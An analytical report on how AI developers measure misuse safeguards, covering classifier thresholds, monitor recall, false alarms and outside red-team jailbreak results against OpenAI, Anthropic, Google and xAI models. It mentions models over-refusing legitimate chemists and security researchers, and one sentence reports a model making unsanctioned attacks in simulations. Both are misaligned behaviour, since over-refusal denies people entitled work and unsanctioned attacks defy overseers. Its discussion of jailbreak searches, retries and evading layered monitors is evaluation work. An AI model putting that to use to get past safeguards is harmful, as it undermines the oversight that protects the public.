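Each of these systems depends on someone deciding what counts as harmful. The decision is easy for clearly malicious work, such as developing advanced malware and releasing it indiscriminately, which OpenAI forbids. It is also easy for low-risk work, which OpenAI wants its models to help with even in advanced biology. Most of the hard decisions concern high-risk dual-use work, which falls between the two.

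The subject of a request is a poor guide to whether it will be blocked. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, says that dual-use techniques include penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), malware analysis and large-scale scanning. OpenAI allows security education, debugging, human-led vulnerability research and the automation of a company's own security operations. It restricts automated vulnerability research at scale and the chaining of several exploits against live systems that belong to someone else.

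In biology and chemistry, OpenAI restricts help that would make dual-use laboratory work easier. Its examples include troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment, improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, and scaling up a restricted process. All three involve practical laboratory work, which is where OpenAI thinks novices get stuck. Vetted users can get some of this help, but not in the highest-risk categories.

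A classifier often cannot determine from the conversation alone who is asking or why. OpenAI partly compensates by applying different rules to different accounts. When it judges an account to be higher-risk, it can switch Astra to a stricter boundary, under which the model refuses most of the dual-use cyber help that other users receive. The monitors also examine more context for these accounts. Because the same request can be treated differently depending on the account, a detection rate needs to be reported with the setting it describes.

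### Choosing the threshold

A classifier usually produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work. Sharma and colleagues chose the design and thresholds of an early Anthropic prototype for robustness, and it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. No attacker found a universal jailbreak that met the test's criteria, but few customers would accept a service that refused so many requests.

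The improved version lowered the false positive rate to about 1.74% under a similarly broad constitution, partly through higher thresholds and partly because Anthropic had expanded the allowed list and the training data. It also outperformed the prototype on a sample of the recorded attacks, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had designed those attacks against it. A developer that tests a strict classifier and releases a more lenient one needs new evidence for the version it releases.

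Companies choose thresholds in different ways. For its improved chemical-weapons classifiers, Anthropic first set limits on false alarms and then took the highest detection rate available within them. One limit was an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues instead weighted each kind of error: 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. Under these weights, one extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts is as bad as 10 extra points of missed attacks or 25 extra points of wrongly flagged security questions.

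Weights like these favor most users over people whose legitimate work looks like misuse. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security prompts. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. A refusal rate averaged over all users can therefore look negligible even when chemists and security researchers are regularly refused.

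OpenAI has recently moved towards stricter blocking in cybersecurity. It says that Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. That figure alone does not show how much of the increase is real misuse, and OpenAI acknowledges that the change gets in the way of some legitimate users. In ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, these users can easily send a blocked request to a less capable model, so a security engineer whose request is blocked by mistake may still get help with it.

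## What do the published detection rates measure?

A classifier's threshold determines both how much misuse it catches and how many legitimate users it blocks. OpenAI publishes only how much misuse the GPT-5.6 monitor catches. The table gives the two tiers' combined recall on a test set, so a dangerous conversation counts as missed if the topical classifier never sends it to the safety reasoner.

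| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |
| Prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Generation | 89.7% | 79.8% |

A generation is the text the model writes. OpenAI does not define "overall", but it can't be an average of the other two rows, because it is higher than both in each column. A conversation probably counts as detected if the monitor flags the prompt, the generation or both.

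The monitor missed about one in 19 biology examples and nearly one in five cyber examples. The share of dangerous cyber requests that get a dangerous answer could be lower than one in five, because the model itself may refuse a request that the monitor misses. A later review of the account may also catch the user. The misses matter most for dual-use help that the model will try to give, because the monitor is the main barrier in those cases.

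OpenAI reports one set of figures for all three GPT-5.6 models. Luna's first tier lacks the activation-based classifiers that Sol and Terra have, so its recall may differ.

### What went into the test set

OpenAI built the test set from borderline or plausibly high-risk cases in real traffic, conversations from its own investigators that it wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not seen in real use. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples, as did OpenAI employees.

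Constructing a test set avoids the need to search live traffic for rare dangerous conversations. Testers need around 500 dangerous conversations to measure the monitor's recall to within about two percentage points. If one conversation in a million is dangerous, they would have to collect half a billion conversations to find that many. They would also have to search the conversations that the monitor did not flag, since those include the dangerous ones it missed.

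OpenAI has a similar difficulty when it forecasts how often a new model will break its ordinary content rules. It takes recent ChatGPT conversations, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and labels the results automatically. It warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour, and its forecasts were least accurate in the rarer categories.

Recall on a constructed set doesn't measure recall on live traffic, and the published figures don't show which is higher. Borderline cases are hard to classify, so a set full of them may make the monitor look worse than it is in everyday use. The investigators' cases may make it look better, because they are conversations that someone at OpenAI already knew about and so exclude misuse that nobody noticed. The synthetic examples cover only the kinds of misuse that OpenAI thought of.

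The share of each kind of example could also make a large difference. OpenAI reports results on real and synthetic data separately when it tests whether its models, without the monitor, respond safely to cyber requests. All six models tested did better on the synthetic data. GPT-5.5 scored 92.8% on data from real use and 97.5% on synthetic data, and Sol scored 98.1% and 99.8%.

If the monitor also catches synthetic examples more easily than real ones, its overall recall depends on the share of synthetic examples in the test set. For example, a hypothetical monitor that catches 99% of synthetic examples and 75% of real ones would have a recall of 94.2% on a test set that is 80% synthetic, but 79.8% on one that is 20% synthetic. These figures are close to the ones OpenAI reports for biology and cybersecurity. There is no evidence that the mix of examples explains the real difference between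 the two domains, but OpenAI doesn't publish the shares, so nobody outside the company can rule it out.

The monitor is supposed to detect high-risk activity as OpenAI's policy defines it, which is broader than malicious activity. In the biology taxonomy that OpenAI published in 2025, the high-risk dual-use category can include work on vaccines and other treatments, if helping with it would also make it easier to design or modify a self-replicating biological agent. A vaccine researcher's conversation can therefore count as a successful detection, so the 94.8% does not measure the share of would-be attackers that the monitor stops.

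Recall also counts every miss equally. Missing mostly borderline dual-use biology questions would be much less worrying than missing mostly requests for help with a weapon. OpenAI separates severe from dual-use prompts when it tests the model's refusals in biology, but not when it reports the monitor's recall. Testers also differ on which requests a model should refuse. OpenAI reports that Sol with its safeguards scored only 66.2% on SecureBio's refusal test, which uses SecureBio's own judgement of what a model should refuse.

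### Missing details

Besides the share of each source, OpenAI does not publish the number of examples, a confidence interval or the false positive rate.

Without the number of test examples, readers can't tell how much of a score is luck. If the biology figure came from 100 dangerous examples, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 89% to 98%, which corresponds to a miss rate of about 2% to 11%. With 1,000 examples, the interval would narrow to about 93% to 96%. Even a narrow interval accounts only for sampling error, not for bias from an unrepresentative test set.

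OpenAI does publish intervals for some other tests. One test ran a fixed set of jailbreaks against its models with the production classifiers switched off. Sol refused 10.3% of the severe biology prompts, with a 95% interval from 7.4% to 13.5%. In the ordinary refusal test, the same model handled 94.3% of severe biology prompts safely. The low score is not surprising, because OpenAI had other models write the jailbreaks specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, but it shows how far a score can fall when prompts are designed to get past a model's refusals.

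OpenAI also does not say whether it kept the monitor's test examples separate from the data it used to improve the monitor, though it does say that it held some of the data for its biology refusal tests out of training. If the developers used the monitor's test examples to find and fix weaknesses, the published recall would be higher than the monitor's recall on new cases.

### Earlier figures

In July 2025, OpenAI published more detail in the system card for ChatGPT agent. It tested the two tiers separately, for biology only, and reported precision as well as recall.

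| Tier | What it had to recognise | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Biology, among all other subjects | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponisation or high-risk dual-use help, among other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

For the topical classifier, OpenAI used automatically labelled prompts and answers that resembled its real traffic. It then chose a threshold at which recall would be at least 95%, so the 96.0% recall is largely the result of that choice. Precision is a better measure of the classifier's quality, because it shows how many false alarms OpenAI had to accept to get that recall.

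OpenAI gave the reasoning monitor, the second tier, a much harder test, which included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor and cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Biology experts labelled each example by hand and checked their labels against one another's.

The biology monitor's 2025 figure of 83.8% covers its second tier alone, while the figure of 94.8% from a year later covers both tiers together. Multiplying the two tiers' 2025 recalls (0.960 × 0.838) gives a rough combined figure of about 80%, assuming that the topical classifier recognises dangerous biology as reliably as it recognises biology in general. On that basis, the apparent improvement is about 15 points rather than 11. However, the test sets were different, and the 2025 set included examples chosen because an earlier monitor had failed on them. The monitor may well have improved,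 but the size of the improvement can't be determined from these figures.

No equivalent of the 2025 figures has been published for cybersecurity. OpenAI first applied safeguards for High cyber capability to a general-purpose model in March 2026, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The next system card in the series, for GPT-5.5, describes both tiers of the cyber monitor but reports no recall for biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI later said that GPT-5.6's reasoning monitor performs comparably to GPT-5.5's, which is hard to check without a published figure for GPT-5.5.

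OpenAI makes the same claim about the monitor for Astra and describes the test set in the same words. The GPT-5.6 figures can't be used as estimates of Astra's recall, though, because Astra has its own activation classifiers. They are somewhat more useful for estimating recall on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models from September 2026, because OpenAI gave those models the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. A classifier that reads activations would still need to be tested again on the new model.

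### What recall leaves out about false alarms

A monitor that flagged every conversation would have 100% recall but would be useless. To judge a recall figure, a reviewer also needs to know how many harmless conversations the monitor flags at that recall.

The 2025 precision figures are only a partial answer. For every 100 dangerous examples in its test set, the reasoning monitor caught about 84 and wrongly flagged about 46 harmless ones, a precision of 64.7%. But dangerous conversations are much rarer in live traffic, so precision would be far lower there.

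An example shows how far precision can fall. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous, and its monitor has the 94.8% recall that OpenAI reports for biology. OpenAI has not reported a false positive rate, so this example assumes 0.1%.

| | Dangerous conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | about 95 | about 100,000 | about 0.1% |
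| With a further check | about 95 | about 1,000 | about 9% |

The monitor misses five dangerous conversations, but about 999 of every 1,000 flags are false. The further check in the table keeps every dangerous conversation the monitor flagged and removes 99% of the false alarms. That leaves about 1,100 conversations, few enough for people to read, and roughly one in 12 is dangerous. A real check would lose some of the dangerous ones. If it kept 90% of them, about 85 would remain and overall recall would fall to 85%.

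In this example, recall has almost no effect on innocent users. If recall dropped from 94.8% to 80.6%, the monitor alone would still raise about 100,000 false alarms, and its precision would still be about 0.1%. Halving the false positive rate would halve the false alarms and nearly double the precision. A reader who knows only the recall therefore can't tell how many legitimate researchers the monitor blocks.

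Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for its current system. At that rate, a service that handled the 100 million conversations in the example would refuse 50,000 of them. Even if those included all 100 dangerous ones, 499 of every 500 refusals would be mistakes. For evidence on misses, Anthropic has relied heavily on people who try to defeat the classifiers. These tests come closer to measuring what a determined attacker would face, but they do not measure the share of ordinary dangerous requests that the system catches.

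Google DeepMind's researchers have published both missed detections and false alarms for their cyber probes, and they report false alarms on security questions separately from those on ordinary coding prompts. This is more useful than recall alone because it shows how often harmless prompts are flagged and which users are affected. But the figures are for research probes that read prompts to one model, whereas OpenAI's are for a complete monitor that also reads the answers.

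These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the three companies, because the companies test different parts of their systems, use different examples and define harm differently. A company with a narrow policy and an easy test set could report the best figures and still have the weakest protection.

### Do the two checks miss the same conversations?

The GPT-5.6 table offers an indirect way to test whether different checks fail independently, as developers hope. If the monitor's check on the prompt and its check on the answer made unrelated mistakes, few conversations would get past both. In biology, the share missed by both would be

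(1 − 0.877) × (1 − 0.897) = 0.123 × 0.103 ≈ 0.013

and overall recall would be about 98.7%. The same calculation for cybersecurity gives

(1 − 0.749) × (1 − 0.798) = 0.251 × 0.202 ≈ 0.051

and an overall recall of about 94.9%. OpenAI reports 94.8% and 80.6%. In both domains, about four times as many examples got past the monitor as would have done if the checks had failed independently.

The two checks overlap most in cybersecurity, where they are nearly redundant. The check on the answer caught about 58% of the biology examples that the prompt check missed, but only about 23% of the cybersecurity ones. Reading the prompt as well as the answer raised recall by five percentage points in biology and by less than one point in cybersecurity.

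This calculation assumes that a conversation counts as caught when either check flags it, and that all three rows describe the same examples. It does not work if OpenAI took the prompts and the answers from different conversations.

If the assumption is right, the overlap has several plausible explanations. The same safety reasoner judges the prompt and the answer against the same taxonomy, so if it misclassifies a technique in one, it will probably misclassify it in the other. A mixture of easy and very hard examples would produce the same pattern, because both checks would catch the easy ones and often miss the rest. Some shared misses may also be disagreements about policy, where the experts labelled a borderline conversation high-risk and the monitor did not. Those would be less alarming than real blind spots, but OpenAI's figures don't separate them.

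This affects how a safety case can combine layers. In the refusal test, Sol gave an unsafe answer to 5.7% of severe biology prompts, and the monitor missed 5.2% of the biology examples in its own test set. If the monitor does as well on prompts that get past the model as on that test set, the two rates can be multiplied, and about 0.3% of severe requests would get through both layers. OpenAI trained the two separately, which makes this condition more likely to hold but does not prove it, because a prompt that disguises its purpose well enough to get past the model may also get past the monitor.

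The most useful figure would be the monitor's recall on conversations in which the model has already given a dangerous answer. OpenAI reports something close to this for GPT-5.5. Expert jailbreakers got the model to fail on biological misuse prompts, and the safety classifier then identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. This result is encouraging and more relevant than an average over a general test set, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of jailbreaks, so it can't replace an estimate of recall.

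### From one request to a whole project

Someone planning a serious attack would probably need more than one answer. OpenAI thinks a biological attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over several steps, so it worries less about a single answer getting past one layer of safeguards. It therefore matters how a miss rate for single conversations translates into the chance of completing a whole project.

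Suppose an attacker needs ten cyber answers, and the monitor misses each request independently with probability 19.4%, the miss rate on OpenAI's test set. The chance that all ten requests escape detection is 0.194 to the tenth power, or about one in 13 million. Under the independence assumption, even a recall of 80.6% looks like very strong protection.

However, the calculation allows the attacker only one try at each request. Someone who can rephrase and resend blocked requests needs an average of about five tries per answer, or roughly 50 for the whole project. At the biology monitor's recall, the project takes about 190 tries. With unlimited retries, the attacker would eventually succeed in both cases. The monitor helps mainly by producing a record of blocked requests, about 40 in the cyber example, which gives the developer a chance to notice the account and close it. In *ChatGPT Agent*,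 an outside commentary on the 2025 system, AI Lab Watch doubts that banning users will be effective.

An attacker might also avoid asking for anything the policy forbids. OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps, spread across sessions, accounts and tools, into something harmful. A monitor with perfect recall on single conversations could still miss such a project, because each conversation might comply with the policy.

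The assumption that misses are independent is the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose 19.4% of attackers have a jailbreak that always works, and the monitor always catches everyone else. If all attackers send the same number of requests, average recall is still 80.6%, but the chance that a randomly chosen attacker gets all ten answers is 19.4%, about 2.6 million times higher than if misses were independent. A reviewer therefore can't tell from average recall which case is closer to the truth.

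Real attacks can be much closer to the second case. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, while testing GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, found a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden content on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards. AI Lab Watch pointed to the same risk in the safety case for ChatGPT agent, whose shakiest assumption, it said, was that users could not persistently jailbreak the system. To estimate the risk of a whole project, a developer also needs to know how long it takes to find a reusable jailbreak and how long that jailbreak keeps working.

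## How well do the safeguards hold when testers attack them?

In July 2026, results became public from two outside groups that had attacked the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its testing, often within hours. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran 1,500 attacks on the same model and found no universal jailbreak. These results are compatible because each describes one kind of attacker, with certain access and limited time, and the two kinds had little in common. A developer that uses such a result in a safety case has to show that the attackers it worries about are no better equipped than the testers were.

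### Anthropic's tests of its own classifiers

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of Anthropic's classifiers by finding a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none reported a jailbreak that answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. That threshold was lenient to the attackers, which makes their failure stronger evidence that the classifiers worked. But this prototype was strict and refused more ordinary requests than customers would accept.

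Even a test that finds no jailbreaks helps to estimate an upper limit on how often similar testers would find them. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance that they find none in *T* hours is e^(−rT), which drops below 5% once *r* exceeds about 3/*T*. After 3,000 hours without a jailbreak, similar testers are therefore unlikely to average more than one per 1,000 hours. A more skilled attacker might need far less time, and hundreds of part-time volunteers are not equivalent to one expert who studies the system for months.

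Anthropic also tested its first generation of classifiers with automated attacks. 86% of the attacks succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic reports that a bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, still found one universal jailbreak in these classifiers.

Government testers from AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, attacked several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found universal jailbreaks, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, and Anthropic changed the system's architecture in response.

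For the current generation, which screens traffic with a probe, Anthropic reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic expresses this as a "detection rate" of 0.005 per thousand queries, which counts the vulnerabilities testers found and doesn't measure the classifier's recall. By the same calculation as before, 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak suggest that testers of this kind would need at least 570 hours on average to find one.

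Some jailbreaks that get past a classifier also make the model much less useful. In Anthropic's tests, certain attacks cut the model's score on a set of doctoral-level science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. But the loss varied a lot between jailbreaks, and Anthropic expects that attackers could find new ones that reduce the model's capability less.

In January 2026, Anthropic published its claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The next month, AISI announced an automated attack that it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

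### What a fix proves

OpenAI relied heavily on automated search for universal jailbreaks when it tested GPT-5.6, using over 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single A100 chip. It then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, and counted how many tasks an attacker could complete while the model made hundreds of tool calls.

With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the same model without the jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards running, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the tasks in OpenAI's first round of testing, about 88% fewer than with blocking off. OpenAI then added further protections, and the same attack's success rate fell to 0%.

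This drop shows that OpenAI fixed the attack it had found, but it is weak evidence about how hard it would be to find another. Suppose a model has 50 universal jailbreaks, all equally hard to find. If the developer's fix blocks only the known one, someone who searches from scratch needs only about 2% longer to find one that works. If the fix also blocks 39 others, the search takes five times as long. The known attack's success rate is 0% in both cases, so it doesn't show how many other jailbreaks the fix blocked.

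A developer can learn more by varying old attacks and searching for new ones, and OpenAI did both with Astra. Jailbreaks from earlier testing produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, and neither did systematic variations on known attacks, which suggests that the fixes covered more than the exact attacks that prompted them. But a search for new kinds of jailbreak found some that got help with exploit development. OpenAI added mitigations for these and continues to test them.

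OpenAI estimates that one part of this work on Astra used 200,000 GPU-hours. This doesn't mean the search was less thorough than the one for GPT-5.6, because the estimate excludes the attacking models' computing and OpenAI says its newer attackers get more out of the same amount of computing. Its testers could also read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't.

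### Prompts that defeated an older model

A fixed set of jailbreaks can make a new model look much stronger than its predecessor, as happened when OpenAI tested models on prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. The table gives the share of these prompts that each model refused without the production classifiers.

| Model | High-risk biology | Severe biology | Cybersecurity |
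|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 12.1% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8% | 10.3% | 59.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8% | 73.0% | 87.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3% | 98.2% | 91.5% |

On high-risk biology, refusals rose from 5.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.3% with Astra. Some of this gain comes from how OpenAI built the test. If two models each fall for a random 10% of all possible jailbreaks, and a tester collects only the prompts that defeat the first model, the first scores 0% on them and the second scores 90%, although the two are equally robust. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, makes the same objection, noting that the older models were the targets, while Astra got to "move last".

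A second worry is that Astra may have learned to recognise the style of the attackers used in its training. To check this, OpenAI took half the prompts in each set from a held-out attacker, one it had not used to generate training data. It does not give separate scores for the two halves, but the overall score can be used to calculate a minimum for the held-out half. Astra failed on 2.7% of the high-risk biology prompts, so even if every failure came from the held-out half, it would have refused about 94.6% of the prompts in that half. The same calculation for cybersecurity gives 83%, still well above GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% on the full set.

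Familiarity with the training attackers therefore can't explain most of the improvement. But the held-out prompts don't solve the first problem, because OpenAI's attackers wrote them to beat older models. The size of the improvement is a poor measure of how much harder Astra is to jailbreak for someone who starts working on it today. The scores for GPT-6 Luna call for more caution, because OpenAI thinks some of them may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

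OpenAI has a harder test, in which the attacker reads the model's answers and changes its approach over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in a set number of attempts, so the test gets harder as that number grows. A model that resists 99% of attempts would pass a test of 100 independent attempts only 37% of the time. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those in its training. The LessWrong commentary points out that its worst-case score is still far from 100%, and concludes that a determined person will jailbreak the model. On this view, OpenAI is really relying on the monitoring around the model to catch that person.

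### AISI's attacks on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

AISI attacks the model with that monitoring in place. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked even on tasks in which the model acts over many turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that the final version worked.

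For GPT-5.6, AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and AISI attacked it again. AISI had extensive grey-box access. It could read the exact wording of the policy and the safety reasoner's chain of thought, which is the reasoning this monitor writes before it decides. It also saw in real time how the classifiers labelled its attempts.

By the time of the release, AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They also appeared to preserve the model's performance on public benchmarks of offensive security. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks before launch, but it reports that AISI expects more testing to uncover similar ones.

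These rounds are better evidence about how well OpenAI's fixes work than the fall from 10.0% to 0% on a known attack. In each later round, AISI still got through a system that OpenAI had just improved in response to AISI's findings. If each round took much longer than the one before, the fixes might have been leaving fewer easy jailbreaks to find, but OpenAI does not publish the time for each round.

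Four private firms also attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. They could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifier labels. A jailbreak had to produce forbidden output on several examples to count as universal. OpenAI then tried the successful ones on longer cyber tasks. OpenAI says it mitigated all of the firms' findings before launch, but it does not give their number or severity.

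### The results for Astra

Four private firms also tested Astra, and this time none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This is the best result OpenAI has reported from such a test, and it is consistent with Astra's stronger refusals. But the criteria were stricter than those in the first screen for GPT-5.6. A jailbreak now had to make the model do things the policy forbids and also leave its abilities largely intact. In cybersecurity, the firms tried each candidate on a small part of ExploitBench and then on the full benchmark. A jailbreak that produced forbidden text but left the model too impaired to write an exploit might have counted in the first screen for GPT-5.6 but not in the test of Astra.

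The firms that tested Astra may also have had less access. OpenAI showed the firms that tested GPT-5.6 the monitor's chain of thought. For Astra, it mentions feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguards, but not the chain of thought. OpenAI also does not say how long the Astra tests lasted.

AISI broke GPT-5.6 repeatedly, so a jailbreak test of Astra by AISI would be the natural check on this result. AISI tested Astra before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. But OpenAI's description of Astra's safeguard testing includes no jailbreak test by AISI, and AISI's list of red-team publications includes a study of unsanctioned attacks that Astra made in simulations, but no jailbreak result. Without such a test, it is hard to know how much of the difference between the two models is due to better safeguards and how much to different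 testers.

In biology, SecureBio repeated its refusal test, BioTIER, which also checks whether the safeguards allow benign requests.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests SecureBio wanted refused: refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Benign requests: allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

The share of requests that the model answered against SecureBio's judgement fell by about half, from 33.8% to 17.1%. But the share of benign requests it refused rose from 1% to 4.7%, so part of the improvement may come from the model being more cautious in general.

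BioTIER counts a request as refused if the system blocks it or if a jury of models judges that the reply doesn't really answer it. The remaining replies can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, as SecureBio noted when it tested Sol, so BioTIER's figures do not mean that one in six would-be attackers gets useful help from Astra. SecureBio also applies its own standard, so some of the 17.1% are probably requests that OpenAI intends to allow.

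### Cheap attacks on four companies' models

Most of these tests cover one company's models at a time, but FAR.AI compared four leading models under the same conditions (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). Its researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques, built tools to combine them, and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on each model. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological or cyber threats.

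| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | From expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

In Grok's weakest domain, the cost was only $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay.

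The test is strong evidence that someone with public knowledge and a few hundred dollars could get the two models that failed to answer whole categories of forbidden requests, using attacks that other companies already defend against. The Gemini result also shows that a probe's good scores in a study such as Google DeepMind's do not establish that the full product resists attack.

The conclusion about the other two models is weaker, and FAR.AI stresses that it has not certified them as secure. It used a limited set of readily accessible attacks, and the first version of its standard excludes complex, expensive attacks that adapt to the target. AISI's findings on Sol show how much such a test can miss.

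FAR.AI also argues that attackers can switch between models. If Claude refuses a request, an attacker can take it to Grok, which limits how much one company's safeguards can protect the public. The size of this limit depends on whether the other model can give the attacker the help they need, and FAR.AI did not measure how useful the forbidden answers would be.

A jailbreak doesn't have to be universal to have serious consequences. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government restricted access to it within days because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the problem had been addressed. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes the alleged jailbreak as narrow. FAR.AI counted only attacks that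 worked on most requests in a domain, so its results would not have included a narrow jailbreak like this one.

### Why the testers disagree

The tests of OpenAI's two most recent flagship models differ in almost every respect.

| Tester and model | What the tester had | Effort | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, GPT-5.6 | Monitor's reasoning, policy wording, live labels | Several rounds, often hours per jailbreak | Universal cyber jailbreak | Found in every round |
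| Four firms, GPT-5.6 | Monitor's reasoning, live labels | Over a month | Forbidden output on several examples | Findings, all mitigated before launch |
| FAR.AI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Public techniques, own tools | 1,500 attacks | Over three quarters of requests in a domain | None |
| Four firms, Astra | Feedback on blocking decisions | Not published | Forbidden help with abilities largely intact | None |

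Access probably explains much of the gap between AISI's and FAR.AI's results. A tester who can read why the monitor blocked an attempt doesn't have to guess what to change next, as someone who sees only a refusal would. An ordinary attacker would therefore need longer than the few hours AISI took, though no published test measures how much longer.

Testers may also avoid the penalties that slow down a real attacker. When AISI tested OpenAI's biology safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave it versions of the model without some guardrails, and switched off certain mitigations and enforcement so that AISI could examine individual parts of the system. A real attacker who triggered as many blocks as the testers did might lose their account before finding a way through. These results are good evidence of a classifier's strength, but they overstate how easily an outsider could defeat the whole system.

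Access explains less of the difference between AISI's results and the private firms' results on GPT-5.6, because the firms had nearly as much access as AISI. The firms may have found equally serious jailbreaks, since OpenAI says only that their findings were mitigated. The contrast between the failures on GPT-5.6 and the clean result on Astra is harder to explain, because the model, the testers' access and the criteria all changed.

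The domain also matters, because AISI's findings on GPT-5.6 all concern cyber misuse. OpenAI does not report whether AISI also looked for biological jailbreaks in those rounds, so their absence from OpenAI's account is not evidence that the biology safeguards held. Timing may also have mattered. AISI attacked GPT-5.6 while OpenAI was still changing it, and FAR.AI published its results almost three weeks after the launch, by which time OpenAI had worked on the jailbreaks that AISI reported.

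Companies and testers could reduce some of this confusion by rating jailbreaks on a common scale. The Frontier Model Forum has drafted one for cyber misuse, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes. It gives each jailbreak up to three points for how much ability it adds beyond what an attacker could get elsewhere, how many kinds of task it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The first score matters most. On that score, a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets zero, and one that performs like a model without safeguards gets three. The jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.6 would probably score high on added ability, because the model seemed to lose little ability under them. A narrow jailbreak like the one alleged for Fable 5 would score low on how many kinds of task it covers. The Forum advises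 against relying on the draft yet.

### Are the safeguards getting harder to break?

The clearest sign of progress is the increase in the time AISI's own experts need to jailbreak a model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for certain kinds of malicious request, the later one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies describes what appears to be the same comparison, with the time rising from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

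AISI nevertheless broke every system it tested. Seven hours is about one working day, a small obstacle for a group prepared to spend months on an attack. It may still deter casual misuse, and it gives the developer more failed attempts to detect. There is little sign that the time needed has kept rising. AISI needed six hours for GPT-5.5 and often only hours for GPT-5.6, though its access and the kinds of request may have differed from the earlier comparison.

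Davies attributes the gains to the engineering that some companies put into safeguards. Across the models AISI examined, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). FAR.AI's results fit this, since the four models it tested were all among the most capable available, but the cost of breaking them differed more than a hundredfold. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak.

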